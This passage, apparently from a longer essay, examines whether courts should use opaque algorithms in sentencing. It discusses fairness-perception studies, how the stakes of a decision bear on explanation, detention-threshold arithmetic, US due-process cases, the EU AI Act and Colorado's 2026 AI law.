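In the sentencing story alone, using an algorithm lowered fairness ratings by about 0.56 points, which was not clearly different from its effect in the camera dispute. Holding a hearing also raised the algorithm's ratings, even though John was talking to a computer that transcribed his speech. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and reached a decision people could follow seemed about as fair as a human who did neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia conclude that better procedures could make up for the lack of a human judge. But their comparison is between a good automated procedure and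 a poor human one. A defendant who already gets a hearing and reasons from a judge would still think she was losing something if an algorithm replaced the judge.

The researchers also tried to find out why people preferred the human. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29 per cent of the difference, beliefs about thoroughness 27 per cent, and the feeling that John had a chance to put his case only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that nobody can check, but they suggest that many people would change their minds about algorithms if they thought them more accurate.

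Newer experiments add a human who reviews the algorithm's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human had the final say, people considered the procedure as fair as an entirely human one, even if the human barely looked at the recommendation. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human ones, and rated decisions by AI alone as less fair.

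Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a bad system look respectable. Their participants would have been nearly as happy with Judge Joe, who never overrules his program, as with a judge who thinks about each case. Having a human involved fully reassured white participants and conservatives, but only partly reassured Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 study in which members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than other Americans did. People who expect unfair treatment from human judges may find a human's presence less comforting, which would explain both results, but neither study establishes this.

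#### Why trust is not consent

These participants rated how fair a procedure seemed when it was applied to John Smith. None of them faced prison or was asked to consent to anything. Someone can think a procedure is fair and still refuse it for herself, or agree to one she distrusts because the alternative is worse. Even if 90 per cent of the public trusted a system, their trust would not amount to consent from a defendant in the other 10 per cent.

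People can also choose a decision-maker and later dislike its decisions. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker. Yet they rated humans' decisions more favourably. A defendant might likewise choose the system and resent its sentence. Her resentment wouldn't cancel her consent, but a government couldn't cite how many defendants chose the system as proof that they were content with their sentences.

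Explanations make people more willing to accept decisions that go against them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation.

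| Average on a scale of 1 to 7 | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how it works) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

These are large differences for a few sentences of text. People's feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. That fits the view that a court owes people reasons as a matter of respect, but a false explanation can also make people feel respected. ResponseSource doesn't report any comparison between accurate and misleading explanations.

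People sometimes accept an explanation that tells them nothing. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the request was for a few pages, 60 per cent of people agreed without being given a reason, and 93 per cent agreed when told "because I have to make copies". When the request was for more pages, the empty reason made no difference. Defendants facing prison may also read an explanation more critically than volunteers imagining a lost case.

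The fall in intended appeals would be welcome if the explanations deterred only people whose sentences were correct. If they also deterred people with a good case, courts would correct fewer mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving people a mixture of correct and incorrect sentences with honest explanations. A useful explanation should make people with incorrect sentences more likely to appeal, even if it lowers average trust.

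## How the stakes of a decision change the answer

In Ellen Langer's photocopier experiment, an empty reason persuaded people only when letting a stranger go first would delay them very little. Many people similarly expect that a defendant who could lose more in court can demand a better explanation. But he also has more to gain from a correct decision, and an opaque system may be more likely to make one.

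The stakes of a decision depend on what people lose if it is wrong, who loses it, whether the loss can be reversed, and whether the person affected can go elsewhere.

| Decision | How bad a mistake can be | Can anyone undo it? | Who suffers? | Can the person leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | A small sum | A refund undoes nearly all of it | The driver | No |
| Loan | From inconvenience to a lost home | Partly, if another lender agrees in time | The applicant, or the lender if the borrower can't repay | Usually |
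| Medical diagnosis | Death | Sometimes, if another test catches it | The patient, whether she gets too little treatment or too much | Usually |
| Bail | Months in jail, and perhaps a job | A later hearing can free the defendant but can't return the time | The defendant, or a victim if a judge frees the wrong person | No |
| Prison term | Years | An appeal can cut only the years still to come | The prisoner, or a victim if the term is too short | No |
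| Death sentence | A life | Only before the execution | The prisoner | No |

Sentencing differs from medical testing partly in who bears the harm of a mistake. Severity alone doesn't account for the difference, since patients rely on tests they couldn't explain even though a missed cancer is worse than six months in prison. But a patient can see another doctor, and she bears the harm of both a missed disease and a false alarm, so she is well placed to choose which to risk. A sentencing mistake in the defendant's favour may instead harm a stranger.

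Whether someone can leave may depend on what other institutions do. Kyle Behm was free to apply to other employers, but they all used a personality test and rejected him.

### The claim that higher stakes demand an explanation

Moore, Gill and colleagues defend the common view in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025). They accept that opaque commercial systems might be fine for recommending films or translating speech, but they oppose using them in criminal justice because taking away someone's liberty is among the gravest things a government can do. They define transparency as a description that judges and defendants can understand, which need not include the program's source code.

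Film recommendations differ from sentencing decisions in more than severity, however. A viewer can quickly tell that a recommendation is bad and stop watching, but a defendant cannot check whether his risk score is accurate or refuse the sentence. People might therefore reject opaque systems in court for reasons that have little to do with the size of the harm.

To see what size does by itself, suppose one system makes 90 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and another makes 72. If every mistake costs *c*, the expected harm is 90*c* for the first system and 72*c* for the second. The second is better whether *c* is the price of a parking fine or ten years of someone's life. If there are several kinds of mistake, the harm is

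*n*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*c*₂ + *n*₃*c*₃ + …

where *n* is the number of mistakes of each kind and *c* is what each one costs. Making every mistake ten times as costly multiplies both systems' totals by ten, so the better system stays the better one.

Higher stakes make it more important to choose the right system, but they don't determine which system is right. If the opaque system makes fewer mistakes, higher stakes increase the harm of rejecting it. Anyone who thinks explanation matters more in a murder case than in a parking dispute needs a reason other than the higher stakes.

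### What higher stakes can change

One such reason is that an explanation costs roughly the same whatever the decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, the inspectable system left 18 fewer people with a wrong sentence than the opaque one. Suppose that lawyers and clerks need an extra $500 per case to inspect the system and explain its results, or $500,000 altogether. Inspection then pays for itself once the harm of a wrong sentence is worth more than

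$500,000 / 18 ≈ $27,800.

If the decisions were $60 parking fines, the court would spend half a million dollars to save drivers $1,080. The spending is much easier to defend for prison terms. Under American law, people wrongly convicted of federal crimes can receive up to $50,000 for each year in prison. By that measure, inspection would be worthwhile if the average mistake added about seven months to a sentence. But the $50,000 is a ceiling chosen by Congress, and a lost year may be worth far more to a prisoner.

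The calculation counts a corrected mistake as harmless. If each one still does 20 per cent of the harm of an uncorrected mistake, the gain falls from 18 mistakes to the equivalent of 10.4, and the break-even point rises to about $48,100. Above about 47 per cent, the limit worked out earlier, inspection is never worthwhile, and higher stakes make it a worse choice. An appeal that takes a year comes too late for someone with a six-month sentence, but it can spare someone else most of an undeserved ten-year sentence. Longer sentences therefore strengthen the case for inspection, because each mistake does more harm and there is more time to correct it.

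The same calculation could also justify spending $500 a case on a more accurate opaque system, or on testing the one the court already has. High stakes are a reason to pay for preventing mistakes, so the court has to compare explanation with other ways to do so.

#### Rare disasters

Harm may also grow faster than the number of years or dollars. If one system makes 40 mistakes that each impose one unit of undeserved punishment, and another makes 6 mistakes that each impose six units, the totals are 40 and 36, so the second system looks slightly better. If a unit is a $60 fine, that seems right, since few people would be ruined by losing $360. But if a unit is a year in prison, many people would prefer the first system. Six undeserved years can end a man's marriage and career and make him miss most of his children's childhood, which is arguably more than six times as bad as one undeserved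 year.

Opacity makes this worse if nobody can tell in advance where the disasters will happen. Anyone can work out the worst score a points card could give a particular defendant, but a neural network may produce a strange result for an unusual file. Even without an explanation, courts can limit the damage by capping how far the network may raise a sentence, but they would still need a way to spot strange results below the cap.

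#### Rights

Some rights depend on the stakes but not on a calculation of total harm. A poor defendant in the United States has a right to a free lawyer if the court will jail him for even a day, but the Constitution doesn't guarantee him one for a minor offence if the court only fines him. Once he has the right, a judge can't refuse him a lawyer on the ground that the money would prevent more wrongful convictions elsewhere.

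Moore and colleagues rely mostly on rights of this kind. They compare an opaque system to an accuser the defendant can't face and a witness he can't question. The comparison works better at trial than at sentencing. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the US Supreme Court let a judge base even a death sentence partly on information from people the defendant couldn't cross-examine. A right to answer the case for a longer sentence is easier to defend, and it supports explaining a score to the defendant even if doing so wouldn't reduce the total number of mistakes.

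However, calling an explanation a right doesn't settle how much harm that right can justify. A court that chose a less accurate system because its decisions could be explained would still imprison some people needlessly.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that high stakes in medicine favour the more accurate system, even if nobody can explain it. Put as steps, the argument is:

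1. Doctors often have better evidence that a treatment works than they have for any theory of why it works.
2. So careful tests of a system's results can be a better reason to trust it than an explanation of those results.
3. A less accurate system misses diseases and sends healthy people for needless tests and treatment.
4. So doctors should not prefer a less accurate system because it is easier to understand, unless this brings patients some benefit that makes up for the harm.

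Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have also harmed patients by trusting explanations too much. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

Even when a medical program does well in a laboratory, London would limit it to tasks for which researchers have tested it, compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards.

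London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients, which seemed absurd, but they did die less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct how it handled asthma. London replies that the network could be right about patients who receive normal care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care.

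A court could make the same mistake. Suppose men under close supervision reoffend less because of the supervision. A program trained on their records might rate them low risk, and a judge who then ended the supervision would remove what kept their risk low. A list of the program's factors might alert her to the problem, but it might also mislead her, since people who can see a model's factors may assume that those factors cause the outcomes it predicts.

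Critics of London reply that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well. If doctors ignore or misread results they can't interpret, a slightly less accurate system that they can interpret could do more good. A court should likewise compare the decisions judges make when using each system, as well as the systems' forecasts.

#### Where sentencing differs

Doctors and patients usually agree that the patient should live longer and suffer less, so they can judge a system by whether it helps with both. Sentencing has several aims, and people disagree about how to weigh them, so they lack the agreed measure of success they would need to trust a system based on its test results.

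A patient also takes a risk for her own benefit. If a program is right 90 times in 100, she may sensibly accept the chance that it is wrong about her, because following it gives her the best chance of getting well. A court that keeps a man in prison because of a forecast burdens him for the benefit of others. The program's average accuracy may be a good reason for the public to want it, but a weaker one for him to accept it.

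Medical decisions are more like sentencing when they confine a person partly to protect others. In such cases, American law requires more than a doctor's good record, and few people think the doctor's accuracy makes a hearing unnecessary. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state needs clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely against his will.

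Finally, outcomes are harder to check. A trial like the one in Dane County can help test forecasts, as clinical trials test drugs, but no such trial can show that a burglar deserved a three-year sentence.

London's argument is therefore reasonably strong for a narrow, well-tested forecast, such as whether a defendant will miss his next hearing. It gives much less support to a program that chooses the sentence, because sentencing has no real equivalent of the tests that justify trusting a medical system.

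### Harsh mistakes and lenient mistakes

The scaling argument assumed that every mistake becomes more serious at the same rate, but people often disagree about which mistakes are worse. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. This doesn't transfer directly to sentencing, where the court has already found the person guilty, but many people still think the state should take more care to avoid punishing too much than too little.

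Politics tends to push the other way. If a parole board frees a man who then kills someone, the newspapers will name the victim, but if it keeps a harmless man locked up for three more years, nobody can show that he would have committed no crime. Officials who hear only about lenient mistakes may come to think that those are the only ones that matter.

#### When a forecast justifies detention

A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a man will reoffend if released. Let *D* be the cost of detaining him when he would not have reoffended, and *R* the cost of releasing him when he does. Detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, and releasing him has an expected cost of *pR*. Detention is the less costly choice when

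*p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*).

Suppose a parole board is deciding whether to keep a burglar in prison for another year, and thinks a needless year is three times as bad as the burglary he might commit. Then *D* is 3, *R* is 1, and the threshold is 3/4, or 75 per cent. If a well-tested program estimates his chance of committing another burglary at 60 per cent, the board should release him.

If the 60 per cent referred to a serious assault, which the board thinks is twice as bad as a needless year, *R* would be 6 and the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent, so the board should detain him. But a high COMPAS score for violence would not usually justify detention even at that threshold, since only 20 per cent of such predictions came true in ProPublica's audit.

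The threshold depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. If both become twice as bad, the threshold stays the same, and so does the ranking of two systems.

The rule treats detention as harmless if the man would have reoffended, although he loses a year of his life in that case too. If that year counts in full, detention does harm *D* in every case and the threshold becomes *D*/*R*. The board would then need a probability above 50 per cent to detain him for the assault, and could never justify detaining him for the burglary. Many people would add that no forecast can justify holding him longer than his crime deserves.

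An opaque system can supply the probability as well as a transparent one, as long as about 60 per cent of the people it rates at 60 per cent reoffend. A label such as "high risk" is much less useful. Moore and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors greatly overestimated the probabilities behind such labels. They also note that many tools group minor and serious arrests together, so a judge cannot tell what *R* is. They want tools to report the size of the risk and the outcome it refers to.

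A "high risk" label also hides a moral choice about where "high" begins. A company that sets the cut-off in effect chooses how many needless years in prison to accept in order to prevent one crime. Officials can publish and defend that choice even if nobody can explain the forecast.

#### Using opaque systems only to reduce sentences

If mistakenly harsh sentences are worse than mistakenly lenient ones, courts could let an opaque system shorten sentences but never lengthen them. A judge would first choose a sentence and explain it, and the system could then recommend a reduction. Virginia used risk scores in roughly this way to divert nonviolent offenders from prison.

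Using an opaque system only to shorten sentences is the easiest use to defend, but it can still lengthen some sentences if people raise the starting point. Suppose 100 burglars would each get 36 months, and the system takes 12 months off for the 40 it rates safest. The average falls to 31.2 months. If judges or legislators think this is too lenient, they may raise the normal sentence to 40.8 months to bring the average back to 36. The other 60 burglars then serve nearly five months more than they would have without the system, because it didn't rate them among the safest.

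Something similar may happen without anyone planning it, as in Virginia, where longer sentences for some nonviolent offenders cancelled out the reductions for others.

A burglar who is refused the reduction also has a complaint, even if the starting point stays the same. He can ask why another man with a similar record will go home a year earlier. If the reductions go mostly to people with steady jobs and settled homes, the policy may reward wealth. The victim of someone released early may also want to know why the court let the offender out, so the public still has a claim to reasons when a court is lenient.

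Theories of desert also differ on this policy. The criminologist Norval Morris thought that desert sets only rough limits on a punishment, which leaves room to reduce a sentence on other grounds. On a stricter view, two equally bad burglaries deserve the same sentence, so reducing one sentence based on risk condemns that burglary too weakly.

Courts that try the policy should set the normal sentence without using the system, publish the average each year, and let a judge reconsider any refusal. The yearly average would show whether the normal sentence was rising, and anyone who was refused could argue their case to a judge.

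### How the law responds to stakes

Judges and legislators already adjust their requirements to what a person could lose, but they sometimes require less when the potential loss is greater.

#### Death and lesser punishments

Daniel Gardner killed his wife in Florida in 1973. The jury advised a life sentence, but the judge read a presentence report, part of which the defence never saw, and sentenced Gardner to death. Florida's highest court upheld the sentence without seeing that part. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for three justices that death differs from other punishments "in both its severity and its finality". They concluded that a court could not sentence Gardner to death based partly on information he had no chance to deny or explain.

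The state had argued that disclosing such reports would cause delay. Stevens answered that time spent checking an important fact would be well spent if it made the difference between life and death. This is close to the argument that explaining a decision takes a fixed amount of effort, while the harm from a mistake varies. He also wanted the appeal court to have the whole report, even when there might be good grounds for hiding part of it from the defendant.

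Justice Byron White agreed with the result but expressly limited his reasoning to death sentences. That limit fits the view that death is different from every other sentence, because the state can still release a living prisoner. But the state can't give back thirty years already served, and a prisoner may die before anyone discovers the mistake. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), a later case about juveniles, the Court accepted that life without parole shares some features with a death sentence.

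The U.S. Supreme Court justices in *Gardner* also considered secret information that helps a defendant. Stevens thought there would be no reason to hide it. That makes sense when secrecy protects a neighbour who is afraid to criticise a murderer openly. It doesn't apply when a company is protecting a formula or when nobody can explain a network, so it doesn't settle whether courts may use opaque systems only to reduce sentences.

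#### The three-part test

The Court had set out a general method a year earlier in a case about money. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits and argued that the government should have given him a hearing before it stopped paying. *Mathews v. Eldridge* lists three things to consider when deciding how much procedure someone is due:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
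3. the government's interest, including the expense and trouble of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost six to two, according to Constitutional Law Reporter. One point against him was that a wrong decision could be reversed, since a person who won at a later hearing received all the money the government had withheld, as the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), by contrast, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because someone with nothing else to live on might go hungry while waiting.

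The test closely resembles the calculation for the 1,000 sentences. The private interest is the harm of a mistake, the value of the safeguard is the 18 mistakes it prevents, and the expense is the $500,000. The test would favour disclosing the COMPAS formula in Loomis's case, because he could lose years that no one could give back, and showing an existing formula to his lawyer would cost the state little. But the company's secrecy made it hard to estimate how many mistakes disclosure would prevent, and a court might treat that uncertainty as a reason to demand disclosure or as a failure by Loomis to prove his case.

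The Supreme Court doesn't normally use this test for criminal procedure. In *Medina v. California* (1992), it asked instead whether a rule offends a fundamental principle of justice, and looked to history for the answer. This approach protects established rights from being traded away for savings, but it may do little for a defendant who wants a new right, such as a right to have software explained, because that right has no long tradition behind it.

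#### Risk categories in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, including using only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It classes others as high-risk, including systems that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It does not class clerical tasks, such as removing names from judgments, as high-risk.

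The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, subject to human oversight, and suitably accurate. It has no rule for which a court should choose if it can't have both explanation and accuracy. It also puts systems that score borrowers in the same category as those that help judges. Someone who thinks decisions about prison call for far stricter rules than decisions about credit will find the categories too broad.

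The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for listed uses such as courts is 2 December 2027. Until then, a defendant must rely mainly on older data protection and fair trial laws.

#### Colorado's consumer law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, but replaced it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) says the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and its main duties apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the requirement to assess a system's impact every year and focuses on what businesses must tell people about individual decisions.

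Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It exempts "low-stakes or routine" decisions such as scheduling. If a covered decision goes against someone, the business must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained human reconsider the decision.

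The reviewer must look at the available evidence, have the power to change the result and not simply accept the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. These requirements are much stricter than Virginia's rule that a human be involved in a sentencing decision. But businesses need not reveal trade secrets, and the right to correct errors covers only the data that go into a score. Someone in Glenn Rodríguez's position could have the wrong answer corrected but would still have no right to a new score, although the reviewer could decide in his favour despite the old one.

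The law may not take effect smoothly. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over it and that the state attorney general was still working on the detailed rules. Jones Walker adds that a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement, at the parties' joint request.

The Colorado General Assembly did not include criminal sentencing in its list of areas. Someone who is refused a bank loan can use this law to find out what part a program played in the decision, but a defendant sentenced to ten years in prison can't. The defendant does have a lawyer, a public hearing and an appeal, which the bank doesn't offer a loan applicant. But Loomis had all three in Wisconsin and still didn't learn how a program calculated his score.
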